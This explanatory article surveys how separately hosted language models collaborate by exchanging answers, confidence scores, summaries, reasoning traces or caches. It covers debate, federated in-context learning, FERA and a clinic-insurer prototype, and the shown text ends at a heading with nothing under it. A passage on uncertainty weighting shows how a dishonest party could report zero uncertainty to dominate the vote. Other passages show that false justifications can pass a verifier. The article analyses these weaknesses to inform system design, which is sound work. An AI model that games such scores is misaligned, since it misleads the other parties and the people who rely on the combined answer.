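# Collaboration among separately hosted language models that exchange only answers and reasoning text

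## What the parties keep and what they exchange

Several organisations can use large language models to work on a shared problem without pooling their data. A large language model is a program that learns from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. Each organisation runs its own model on its own records and sends the others only text and scores: an answer, a level of confidence, a summary, or the written steps that led to the answer. It keeps its records and its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes.

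A party is an organisation or device that takes part in the collaboration, and a message is any text or score it sends to another party. The arrangement has no settled name. *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "collaborative intelligence". Its definition also covers a phone that passes hard questions to a model in the cloud, but each node still runs a complete model and shares queries, responses, task descriptions and observations, never weights or intermediate calculations.

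Such a system is data-local, which means raw records stay with their owner. It is not necessarily private, because a clinic can keep a patient's file to itself and still include the diagnosis in a message.

Parties can send messages through an aggregator or directly to one another. An aggregator is a server or model that combines the messages it receives and sends back the result. *Federated In-Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of this kind, in which a server and its clients refine answers over several rounds. In the direct layout, the parties write to one another, as in a debate where each model reads and criticises all the other answers. With ten parties, an aggregator receives ten messages and sends ten in each round, whereas direct exchange between all parties takes ninety. Debate adds further traffic because each message includes earlier exchanges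 and so gets longer over time. For N parties over T rounds, Yuan and colleagues put the worst-case traffic on the order of N²T².

The layout also determines who reads each party's messages. An aggregator receives every message, so all the parties must trust whoever runs it. In a full debate, each party sends its text to all the others.

### How text from outside changes an answer

A model's prompt is all the text it receives before it starts to write. Reading the prompt does not change the model's weights, but the prompt can greatly change the answer. When a few solved cases, called demonstrations, come before a new question, a large model tends to follow their pattern. *Federated reasoning LLMs* (Wei, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this ability, in-context learning, as performing a new task from a few examples in the input without adjusting the weights. For example, an insurer might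 show its model five past claims with the decisions on them and then present a sixth.

Many models answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps. This reasoning text also goes by the names chain of thought and reasoning trace. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with a toy problem: A has 5 apples, B has 3 more than A, and C has twice as many as B. A model that answers at once might say 13. One that first writes 5 + 3 = 8 and then 2 × 8 = 16 gets it right. The steps help because a model picks each new piece of text in the light of all the text before it, its own included. If X is the prompt, R the reasoning text and Y the answer, then

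P(R, Y | X) = P(R | X) × P(Y | X, R).

The second factor also explains why exchanging text works, because it doesn't require the same model to have written R. One party can put another party's reasoning in its own model's prompt, and the answer will shift even if the two models share nothing internally.

Messages can also have a lasting effect on the model that receives them. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's behaviour. *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which separate data owners exchange predictions on a shared set of public, unlabelled examples.

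Federated learning, the older way to learn from records that cannot move, usually sends updates to a model's weights. A server sends the current model to each participant, which trains it further on its own data and returns an update. The server combines the updates, in the simplest version by averaging them, and starts the next round. *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) keeps this loop but replaces the weight updates with text. Each party's model solves its own problems and writes up the techniques that might be useful again. A server merges the write-ups into a library of advice and sends it to every party for the next round. The parties share only the library and can go on using quite different models, whereas federated learning typically ends with one shared model.

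### Why parties often cannot share weights

Some parties have no weights to send. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface sees only the model's input and output text, so it cannot take part in weight averaging.

Parties that hold their weights may still be unable to combine them. Averaging two models number by number makes sense only if each number has the same role in both, which is not the case when the models have different architectures, or internal layouts. Parties that start from the same model can also have trouble. To save effort, they often train a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids, B and A. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp, 2026) points out that averaging the Bs and the As separately does not give the average of the products. For example, using single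 numbers instead of grids, if one party has B = 1 and A = 2 and another has B = 3 and A = 4, the products are 2 and 12, which average to 7, but multiplying the averaged parts gives 2 × 3 = 6. Newer methods reduce this error and accept adapters of different sizes, but they still need compatible underlying models.

Abourayya and colleagues calculate how much data ten parties would exchange if each answered 1,024 shared prompts per round, at 128 tokens (word fragments) per answer and two bytes per token. The text for all ten comes to about 5 megabytes, counting both directions. An adapter covering the main layers of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model, comes to about 5.5 gigabytes up and down. They give the ratio as roughly 1,000, but their adapter figure covers only one party, so the ratio per party is nearer 10,000. These figures are calculated, not measured. The difference matters more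 to parties with slow connections. A hospital with a 100-megabit line could move 5.5 gigabytes in under eight minutes, which is tolerable once a day, but a drone on a weak radio link could not.

Privacy rules that restrict sharing data can also restrict sharing model weights and text. Wei and colleagues trace the isolation of valuable records to rules such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data from it, or obtain them by querying it, is insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely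 to be used. Regulators judge this case by case. The opinion does not ban sharing weights, but a hospital that wants to share them as anonymous must first show that they meet this test. A message about an identifiable patient is also personal data, so the rules apply to exchanged text too.

### A clinic, an insurer and a specialist network

*Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (Vaughan and Vaughan, 2025) describes a small working example with three parties. A clinic holds patient records, an insurer holds a membership table and the rules on what each plan pays for, and a specialist network holds extracts from guidance on knee osteoarthritis. Each party runs an agent, here a language model that can call tools such as a file lookup, on its own installation of Orpius, a commercial platform from Outcoder. No agent can open another party's files, and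 an outside caller needs an address and an access key to reach an agent, which it can do only through an entry point set up by the agent's owner.

The exchange begins when a user at the clinic asks the agent to confirm coverage for patient CLN-0001. The agent reads the patient's file, which records moderate symptoms for twelve weeks, difficulty with stairs and prolonged standing, two weeks of anti-inflammatory drugs, and home exercises. To identify the patient to the insurer without giving a name or patient number, the agent computes a pseudonymous token using HMAC-SHA256, a keyed hash function that turns the patient number and a secret key into a 64-character string. The same number and key always produce the same token, and the calculation cannot practically be reversed. Patient numbers are short, so if the clinic used an ordinary hash function, an outsider could hash every number from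 CLN-0000 to CLN-9999 and see which result matched the token. The secret key prevents this. The clinic's installation keeps the key in a secret store and never shows it to the language model.

The first message to cross a boundary goes from the clinic to the insurer. It contains the token, a description of the knee pain and its effects, the drugs and exercises already tried, the proposed treatment ("conservative management") and a question about coverage and prerequisites. The clinic keeps the patient's name, date of birth and patient number. The clinic agent is also instructed to include the duration of the symptoms, but the message that Vaughan and Vaughan print leaves out the twelve weeks. Their trace is simplified, so the duration may have been cut in editing. A form with required fields would catch this kind of omission, which free text permits.

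The insurer's agent looks up the token in its membership table and finds the patient's plan. If coverage depends on whether the treatment is medically appropriate, the agent forwards the clinical description to the specialist without the token.

The specialist's agent compares the description with its guidance and replies with one of three recommendations (appropriate now, appropriate after further steps, or not currently appropriate), a brief justification and, optionally, next steps. In the printed run, the recommendation is "appropriate now", with advice to continue structured physiotherapy. The insurer's agent combines the recommendation with its own lookup and sends the clinic a verdict of clinically appropriate but not covered under the current plan. The clinic's agent passes the verdict to the user.

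That verdict looks wrong. The insurer's rules address only two treatments, hyaluronic acid injections and physiotherapy, and all three plans pay for physiotherapy. The rules don't mention conservative management, so they don't exclude it. Most likely the agent found no matching entry and reported an exclusion. The clinic receives only the finished sentence, so it cannot tell a missing entry from an actual exclusion.

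The token hides less than it seems to. It works only because the insurer's membership table already lists it next to an insurance number and a plan, so the clinic and the insurer must have matched their records before the first message. Vaughan and Vaughan describe a system without shared identifiers in which no other party reconstructs the patient's identity. But the token is in effect a shared identifier, and the claim about identity holds in the prototype because the insurer's table contains no names, whereas a real insurer knows who its members are.

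European guidance supports this reading. Data remain personal if someone can link them back to a person using additional information, such as a secret key, according to the EDPB's summary on pseudonymisation (2025). The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), released for public consultation in July 2026, treat anonymity as relative to who holds the data. The same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). On that view, the token is personal data for the clinic, which has the key, and for any insurer that can match it to a member. The specialist has the best case for calling its copy anonymous because it has only a description of a sore knee, though a rarer condition would weaken that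 case.

The language model's provider may be a fourth reader. Vaughan and Vaughan note that the platform does not send the secret key to the provider. But if a party's model runs on the provider's machines, everything the agent reads from local files, including clinical notes, goes there in the prompt. A party that wants its records to stay on its premises has to run the model there too.

The prototype shows only that the approach is feasible. All the data are synthetic, with five invented patients, and no clinician reviewed the output. Vaughan and Vaughan ran a few manual tests to check that the parts worked. They did not measure accuracy, speed, cost or the handling of failures, or test what happens when a party sends malicious text or a summary accidentally includes an identifier. They list these gaps themselves.

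Anyone who wants to turn such a demonstration into a service, or has to judge someone else's, needs to know whether it works, what the messages reveal, and whether the partners can be trusted. Testing whether it works means measuring how often the trio's combined verdict is right, and whether one system with all three sets of files would do better. The specialist never sees a name in the messages, but over a year it sees many cases from one insurer, and the insurer learns things about its members that might never have appeared on a claim form. Trust matters because the clinic has to act on a verdict it cannot check, from an insurer that saves money when the answer is no.

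## Choosing between answers, summaries and full reasoning

The specialist network in the knee example sent back a recommendation and a brief justification. It could have sent the recommendation alone, or every reasoning step its model wrote. A longer message gives the recipient more information, but it takes longer to write and read and usually discloses more of the sender's records. It can also carry the sender's mistakes into the recipient's reasoning.

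The smallest useful message is a label, chosen from a list that the parties agreed on beforehand. The specialist's three recommendations fit into two bits, and an aggregator can count labels without running a language model. A confidence score, usually from 0 to 100, can be added to an answer to show how likely it is to be right. A short justification gives reasons in a sentence or two. A distilled summary contains the facts and steps the recipient needs to continue the work, without the dead ends. (Summaries can also gather lessons from many problems, as in the library of advice that Yao and colleagues build.) Full reasoning text includes the dead ends too and can run to thousands of tokens for a hard problem.

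*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the difference in length between full reasoning and a summary with a question about which of two magazines started first. Two copies of a model each hold half of the documents, and one finds that *Arthur's Magazine* dates from 1844. Its full output, including its deliberation about what to tell its partner, takes about 480 tokens. A summary that gives the date and asks for the other magazine's date takes about 40. The difference grows over a conversation because the models reread earlier messages at every turn.

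### Internal state as an alternative to text

A model can also send part of its internal state instead of text. As it reads, a model stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache so that it need not recompute them for each new token it writes. A recipient that loads another model's cache gets the results of that model's reading without any text. Copies of the same model can exchange caches directly, but *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that different models generally need a converter because their caches differ in structure and in what the numbers represent.

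Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a system of this kind, FedRefine, in *Federated Inference for Heterogeneous LLM Communication and Collaboration*. They tested it on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a receiving model of 0.6 billion parameters and up to four helpers of 0.5 to 1.5 billion. For each helper they trained a "fuser", a small network that translates the helper's cache, layer by layer, into the receiver's format. With all four helpers, accuracy was roughly 15% higher than when the helpers sent text. However, sending caches took 88 kilobytes per token, about 5,500 times the 16 bytes needed for text. If each helper sent 500 tokens, the receiver would take in 44 megabytes instead of 8 kilobytes.

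Exchanging caches was still faster in these tests, because the helpers did not have to generate text one token at a time. But Chen and colleagues timed only the computation and reported the network load separately. Moving 44 megabytes over a 100-megabit line would add about three and a half seconds.

The 15% figure comes from one dataset and very small models. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), which introduced the method behind FedRefine, reports a smaller accuracy gain over text, about 3.1 to 5.4%, and answers 2.5 times as fast. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), which uses a newer converter, reports exchanges 6.8 times as fast as text. The evidence is therefore stronger for higher speed than for a large gain in accuracy.

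Separate organisations face further obstacles to sharing caches. They usually can't access a rented model's cache, just as they can't access its weights. Ten parties with ten different models need a converter for each direction between each pair, or 90 in all, and replacing one model means retraining 18 of them. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that needs no trained converter, but it works only between models whose caches have the same dimensions. Caches are also harder to check than text because a compliance officer can't read them before they are sent.

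An unreadable message may still expose private information, because the recipient's model can use what it contains. FedRefine protects privacy by having the receiver's model rephrase each question before sharing it. This reduced accuracy by about 3%, and a rephrased question still reveals its subject.

### What a confidence score adds

When two models disagree, their bare answers don't show which model knows the subject better. A confidence score can, and it costs almost nothing to send. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, had pairs of models debate test questions with and without scores. They obtained the scores either by asking the model for a number or from the probabilities that it assigned to the *n* tokens of its answer:

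score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.432 and the score is its cube root, about 0.76. Taking the root keeps answers from scoring low just because they are long.

Models tend to be overconfident, so Lin and Hooi also calibrated the scores so that answers with a score of 80 are right about 80% of the time. One method, Platt scaling, replaces a raw score *s* with 1/(1 + e^−(As+B)), using the values of *A* and *B* that best fit a set of questions with known answers.

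On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B reached 78.3% when they debated without confidence scores and 83.3% with calibrated ones. Llama alone scored 82.0%, so most of the gain only made up for accuracy lost in the debate without scores. The scores also changed how the system settled disagreements between the two debaters, from picking an answer at random to taking the more confident one. This fits an observation in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) that gains from debate often come more from combining answers than from exchanging information. But the scores also affected the debaters' own answers, as Llama's accuracy at the end of the debate rose from 76.7% to 83.4%.

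Each party has to calibrate its own model's confidence scores on questions with known answers. Otherwise, a 90 from the clinic and a 90 from the insurer mean different things. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that models may ignore even calibrated scores. It proposes training them to use the scores, but a party with a rented model may be unable to do that. An aggregator that uses ordinary code to weight the votes by confidence avoids this problem.

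### Justifications and summaries

A justification might help the recipient find a better answer or judge an answer it already has. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) separated the two effects by giving a verifier model a question, the relevant evidence and a proposed answer, and varying only the justification. On 400 questions that require combining several facts, adding the original justification changed accuracy by at most one percentage point on any of three datasets, because the verifier already had the evidence and a proposed answer.

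False justifications had a larger effect on whether the verifier judged the answer to be supported. Zhang and Wu swapped a name or date in the justification, or altered the text to point to a different answer. The verdict changed in 34–55% of cases when the prompt asked the verifier to check the justification, and in 10–22% when it did not. Many of these changes are reasonable, since a justification with a false step gives little reason to accept the answer. But among 42 corruptions that the researchers had confirmed as valid, the verifier still approved 16, and in another 13 it rejected a correct answer because the justification was wrong. A verifier built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its verdict in only 2–8% of cases, perhaps because it relied on the evidence and largely disregarded the justification.

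Sometimes matching the reasons to the answers hardly affects correctness. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), groups of models exchanged answers and reasons on questions from the ARC benchmark. Final correctness was 0.880 when each answer came with its own reasons and 0.887 when the experimenters shuffled the reasons among the answers.

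Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, masked different kinds of content in the messages of five multi-model systems and measured the change in accuracy. The effects varied widely between systems. On mathematics, with one of their two models, masking the reasoning lowered accuracy by 18.63 points in a chain of models with assigned roles but raised it by 18.12 points in a chain without roles. The chain without roles got only 35% right before masking, compared with 60% for the chain with roles, so its messages were probably hurting accuracy. Averaged over all five systems, masking the reasoning lowered accuracy by about one point. Masking the answers raised it by 8.4 points, which suggests that recipients were relying too heavily on earlier answers.

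The models in these three experiments all work from the same information, whereas parties in a data-local system do not. Huang and colleagues tested a setup closer to a data-local system. Each question depends on two paragraphs, and each of two models receives one of them along with four irrelevant ones, so neither can reliably answer alone. Sending only conclusions worked much worse in this setup than in a pipeline where four models with fixed roles pass a problem along. The message needs to include what the sender found and what is still missing. Sending the full output used many tokens in both settings and rarely gave the best result.

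Huang and colleagues propose a summary with three fields: the action taken or requested, the evidence behind it, and the result. They scored answers with F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, one of the datasets with split evidence, the three fields gave an F1 of 69.9. Sending only the result gave 64.3 and used 12.9% more tokens overall. Free-form conversation that kept every message did worst, at 59.5, and used 40% more tokens.

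An evidence field could have shown the clinic the basis for the insurer's verdict on the knee treatment. But it is also the field most likely to leak private records. In the magazine example, it quotes the sender's document directly. A party with patient files would have to replace the quotation with something it is allowed to release, and Huang and colleagues did not test how much that change would reduce accuracy.

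### Passing reasoning from one model to another

Full reasoning text can help a recipient because it contains the answer or because it contains steps that the recipient can build on. If the recipient only copies the answer, the sender could have sent just the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two explanations. Three stronger models, the providers, wrote out their reasoning on each problem. Four weaker models, the receivers, then tried the same problem with the first 10% of that text, the first 20%, and so on up to the whole.

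The receivers worked in two modes. In force-answer mode, the prompt closed the reasoning at the cut, and the receiver had to answer immediately. In free-generation mode, the receiver could continue reasoning from the cut before answering.

When the receivers were given complete traces, they came close to the providers' accuracy. The average gap across all pairs and both modes was 0.17 points on AIME (an American mathematics competition), 0.46 on MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice exam) and 3.63 on ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles). On its own, the weakest receiver solved 16% of the AIME problems, while the providers solved 70–84%. But a complete trace normally includes the answer, so the receivers could have come this close without using any of the reasoning.

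The partial traces on AIME do separate the two explanations. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is hard to guess and easy to find in a text. In force-answer mode, 94.5% of the receivers' first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the solution. In free-generation mode, 88.11% came before that point. Both figures cover only cases in which the provider was right and the receiver succeeded at least once. Receivers that had to answer immediately mostly succeeded only once there was a number to copy, while those that could keep reasoning often found the answer before it appeared in the trace.

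Some of those early successes may not have depended on the trace, since the best receiver solved 46% of the AIME problems without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 494 cases where a receiver failed without a trace and then succeeded with one before the answer had appeared. In 235 of them the trace had mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases. In 234 it had supplied intermediate results, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these categories, and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 cases they checked, so the even split is approximate. Luck may also explain some of the 494 successes, because the receivers tried again at every cut. Even so, this is the best evidence here that useful steps can pass between models.

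The AIME result does not carry over to every task. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct answers in force-answer mode came before the trace stated the answer, because receivers often knew the subject or could choose well among the options. A ZebraLogic answer is a whole table of who lives where and owns what. When receivers first got the table right, they had seen, on average, 82.8% of the correct entries if they had to answer at once and 37.7% if they could keep reasoning.

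A party that wants an immediate answer from its partner's work therefore gains little from a long trace on problems like those in AIME. If its model can keep reasoning, part of the trace may be enough. Cheng and colleagues simulated a provider that stops once four receivers agree on the same answer at two successive cuts. In free-generation mode on AIME, this used about 74% of the provider's reasoning, and accuracy was 0.74 points below the provider's own. The net saving is smaller because the four receivers have to run at every cut.

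### Misleading steps and problems out of reach

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested what happens when the outside text is misleading. They took problems that a model could already solve, let it write part of its reasoning, and then inserted a passage that the same model had written about a different question. Across 15 open models, the average recovery rate was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding.

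High benchmark scores did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average in mathematics, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Anyone choosing a model for collaboration should therefore test recovery directly. Training also affects recovery. Models distilled from a teacher with poor recovery also recovered poorly, even though Li and Goyal trained them only on the teacher's correct solutions. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, raised recovery by 15.3 to 28.9 points.

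Interruptions did the most damage at the very start, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's first paragraph in place, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two of the models. This suggests that a party can take the simple precaution of having its own model restate the question before reading a partner's reasoning. However, the inserted passages were off topic, and a plausible argument for a wrong answer may be harder to recover from.

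Li and Goyal also tested whether models could use correct steps on problems beyond their own ability. They chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and supplied the first 20–80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On mathematics problems that were too hard for all ten models, no model solved more than 9.2%. When problems were selected separately for each model, the models solved 19.7–35.0%, but on average 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the correct answer. On coding problems that were too hard for all the models, scores reached 47.3%, but most of the guidance contained the answer.

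These low rates don't contradict the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose receivers were given many problems they could solve and eventually saw the complete trace. Together, the experiments suggest that another model's steps help most when the receiver can already nearly solve the problem. All the models that Li and Goyal tested have at most 32 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

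### Keeping discussions separate

When parties read each other's reasoning and then vote, several matching votes may stem from one mistake. *SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by confining discussion to three small teams. Each team has an Actor, which proposes an answer, and a Critic, which comments on it. One team answers directly, one grounds its answer in evidence, and one solves the question again and checks alternatives. After four private revisions, each team releases only its final answer. The system uses the majority answer, or the direct team's answer if all three differ.

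Across five models and five question-answering datasets, SEPAL was on average 1.81 percentage points more accurate than a single Actor–Critic pair. Most of the improvement within the teams came from criticism. Four rounds of revision raised the accuracy of the vote by 3.72 points, with 89% of that gain coming in the first round. Later rounds corrected more answers but also made more correct answers wrong. The vote beat the best individual team by only 0.62 points on average.

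That small margin suggests that the teams' errors were far from independent. The teams averaged about 74% accuracy, so if their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on roughly 2% of questions (0.26³), or somewhat more allowing for differences between the datasets. All three were wrong on 13.9%. Separate conversations stop one team's text from misleading another, but all the teams in a run use the same underlying model and learned from the same questions. Organisations with different models and records might make less similar mistakes, though SEPAL does not test this.

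Ren and colleagues did not test a version in which the teams could read each other's arguments, so the gain may come from having three teams rather than from keeping them apart. SEPAL also uses about three times as much computation as the single pair. Ren and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

Separate voting has another limit for data-local systems. Every SEPAL team receives the whole question and can answer it alone. If the clinic knows the symptoms and the insurer knows the plan, a vote between them cannot establish whether the plan covers the treatment, so one of them has to send the other some facts.

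A sensible first question is whether each party can answer from its own records. If so, the parties can answer separately and exchange labels or calibrated answers. If the evidence is split between them, they need summaries that contain the missing facts. Full reasoning is worth sending mainly when the recipient is stuck on a hard problem and can continue from a partner's steps.

| Message | What it suits | What it costs |
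|---|---|---|
| Label | Votes between parties that can each answer alone | A few bits; cannot combine split evidence or explain a mistake |
| Answer with confidence | Votes where some parties know more than others | A few bytes, plus questions with known answers for calibration |
| Short justification | Answers that a person or model will check against evidence | A few dozen tokens; adds little accuracy if the recipient has the evidence, and false reasons can pass the check |
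| Distilled summary | Questions whose evidence is split between parties | About 40 tokens in the example from Huang and colleagues; may quote private records |
| Full reasoning text | Hard problems that the recipient can nearly solve and has time to continue | Hundreds or thousands of tokens, reread at every turn; can distract the recipient and disclose more of the records |
| KV cache | Parties that control their models and have fast connections | 88 kilobytes per token in FedRefine; usually a trained converter for each pair of models, and no text for a person to check |

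## Answering a shared question over several rounds

The simplest way to use several rounds is to let the models read one another's answers and try again. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, did this with copies of ChatGPT. Each copy first answers the question alone. A program then adds the other copies' answers and reasoning to each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response. It repeats this for a set number of rounds.

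In one of their examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 correctly finds 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total, while Agent 1 uses trial and error and gets a total of 225. After reading both solutions, Agent 1 corrects its ruby count but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. In the next round, it accepts Agent 2's answer of 595.

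Three copies debating for two rounds correctly evaluated 81.8% of arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among copies that answered independently and 67.0% for a single copy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, debate scored 85%, voting 81% and a single copy 77%. The four-point lead over voting on GSM8K is weak evidence that debate works better, because the margins of error (±3.5 and ±3.9) overlap and the debaters wrote at least twice as many answers as the voters. But debate sometimes reached the right answer when every copy had started with a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers cannot do.

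Du and colleagues note that agreement isn't guaranteed, though in practice the copies almost always agreed. They found the models rather "agreeable", perhaps because developers train them to follow instructions and please people. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, so quick agreement is a poor sign that an answer is right. Deferring did little harm in these experiments because all the copies had the same knowledge. It is riskier when a party's own records point to the right answer and its partner doesn't have them.

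*Federated Prompting and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Improving LLMs Answering* (Liu, Pang and Fan, 2023) instead uses a central service to combine answers. Its users have no models of their own and all query the same one in the cloud. When a question arrives, the service searches a database for similar questions from other users. If it finds the same problem in different words, the model answers each version and the service returns the most common answer. When asked how many chickens and rabbits were in a barn with 32 heads and 100 feet, the model answered 24 chickens and 8 rabbits for one wording, and 20 and 12 for another. The right answer is 14 and 18, so voting would help only if enough other wordings produced it.

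If the similar problems have different numbers, the service cannot take a vote among their answers. Instead, it puts those problems and the answers chosen by earlier votes in the prompt as examples, with a warning that they may contain errors. The warning alone improved accuracy by about 2%.

Liu and colleagues report gains of 14–18% from voting and 10–15% from the demonstrations, both compared with a single step-by-step answer. Much of the gain from voting may come from taking more answers. The service stores users' questions centrally, so their data does not stay local. But its reuse of combined answers as demonstrations anticipates later systems, which give each party a model and keep that party's examples local.

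### Using private examples without sending them

*Federated In-Context Learning* describes Fed-ICL, a system in which an aggregator has questions and other parties have relevant solved examples. The aggregator sends out its questions, and each party's model answers them using that party's own examples. The parties return their answers as text, the aggregator combines them, and the next round refines the result. No party sends its examples or its model's weights.

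An insurer's past claims can thus improve an answer without leaving the insurer's files, though the insurer never sees the final version. Wang and colleagues report that Fed-ICL performs strongly on standard question-answering benchmarks with little communication.

The aggregator still has to decide what to do when the answers conflict. A party with unsuitable examples may be wrong, and two parties can make the same mistake. FERA, a later system from largely the same team, addresses this by asking for reasoning and a measure of uncertainty with each answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FERA*, describe rounds with the following steps:

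1. The aggregator sends every party its questions, along with the current reasoning text for each.
2. Each party puts this material in its model's prompt as demonstrations and has the model refine the party's private examples. The refined examples stay with the party.
3. The party's model answers the aggregator's questions with the help of those examples. For each question it returns reasoning text, a final answer and an uncertainty score.
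4. The aggregator's model compares the replies and writes a combined solution to each question.
5. The combined solutions go out to the parties as the starting point for the next round.

One of the three conference reviewers singled out the second step as new, because most earlier training-free methods pass information only from the parties to the aggregator. In FERA, the parties' examples also improve from round to round. The same loop could spread errors, since a wrong combined solution becomes a demonstration for every party. Parties should keep their original examples so they can undo a bad refinement.

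Prompts have limited room, so FERA must also choose among examples. It uses maximal marginal relevance, a method that favours examples close to the question but unlike those already picked. For the barn problem, a second puzzle about chickens and rabbits would add little to the first, but a problem about adult and child tickets might add more. FERA measures similarity by using Sentence-BERT, a small language model, to turn each example into a list of numbers and then comparing the lists.

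To illustrate the fourth step with the barn problem, suppose one party answers 14 chickens and 18 rabbits, and two parties answer 20 and 12. The aggregator's model sorts the replies by final answer and summarises each group's argument. It then checks each party's reasoning against the summary of the other group's argument. Twenty chickens and 12 rabbits have 88 feet, not 100, so this check should expose the majority's mistake. Finally, the model writes a new solution that gives more weight to the parties with lower uncertainty.

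Wang and colleagues call this procedure "self-critique", but a reviewer noted that the aggregator's model does the critique, not the model that wrote the reasoning. The researchers agreed to clarify the term. The distinction matters because a capable aggregator might correct the parties' work mainly from its own knowledge, a possibility the reviewers returned to when they judged the results.

### Weighting answers by uncertainty

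FERA's uncertainty score comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the options for one token, the entropy at that point is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it rises as the probability spreads out. A split of 95% to 5% gives about 0.2, and a split of 60%, 30% and 10% gives about 0.9. A simple way to score a whole reply is to average the entropy over its tokens.

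The aggregator can weight each party in proportion to exp(−u), where u is the party's uncertainty score. Suppose one party answers A with an uncertainty of 0.2, and two parties answer B with uncertainties of 0.9 and 1.0.

| Party | Answer | Uncertainty u | exp(−u) | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.2 | 0.819 | 0.514 |
| 2 | B | 0.9 | 0.407 | 0.255 |
| 3 | B | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.231 |

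Answer A wins by 0.514 to 0.486, although most parties chose B. If Party 1 has good examples for this question and the others are guessing, the weighting has corrected the majority's mistake. FERA's aggregator uses the weights for the same purpose, but it writes a combined solution instead of only counting votes.

The rule also favors a party that is confidently wrong. If the correct answer is B, Party 1 still wins with the same numbers, because the aggregator weights votes only by uncertainty score. Any score below about 0.26 is enough to win against these two opponents. A dishonest party could report zero and take 56% of the vote. Wang and colleagues assume that parties do not manipulate their scores, and they do not present uncertainty as a security measure.

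The aggregator can limit the damage from a confident mistake by rejecting impossible scores. Entropy cannot be negative, so no party's weight should exceed 1, but a reported entropy of −2 would give a weight of 7.4 if the aggregator accepted it. With the limit in place, two opponents who each report an entropy below 0.69 will always outvote a single party. A confident mistake therefore does the most harm on hard questions, when the other parties are unsure.

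An honest party can cause the same problem. A reviewer observed that FERA is meant to handle models that are confidently wrong outside their field, and that their wrong answers have low entropy by definition. Wang and colleagues replied that entropy only adjusts the weights and that the critique can catch weak reasoning by comparing it with other solutions. That is plausible for the barn problem, where anyone can count the feet, but less reassuring for a diagnosis, because the aggregator may have no independent way to check a fluent argument.

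A model's uncertainty carries some information about whether its answer is correct. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* uses the way uncertainty rises or falls during a model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer is right. The best result across five models was an AUROC of 0.807, which means the method ranked a correct piece of reasoning above an incorrect one about 81% of the time. This signal can improve a weighted vote, but on individual questions it will often favour a model whose answer is wrong.

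As with stated confidence, entropy scores from different models may not be comparable. FERA normalises the weights for each question so that only the parties' relative uncertainty matters. Wang and colleagues say this avoids the problem, but it cannot remove a consistent difference between models. If one party's model tends to score 0.5 lower than the others at the same accuracy, the exponential rule multiplies its weight by about 1.65 on every question. FERA's accuracy remained stable in tests with models of different sizes and different amounts of output randomness, which suggests that the problem was small in those settings. Parties with very different models should still calibrate their scores.

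A party whose rented model returns only text cannot calculate entropy. It could instead ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers and see how often they agree. Wang and colleagues found that both methods showed trends similar to entropy's. Repeated sampling costs more, though. An aggregator that receives different measures also has to put them on a common scale.

### What the convergence proofs cover

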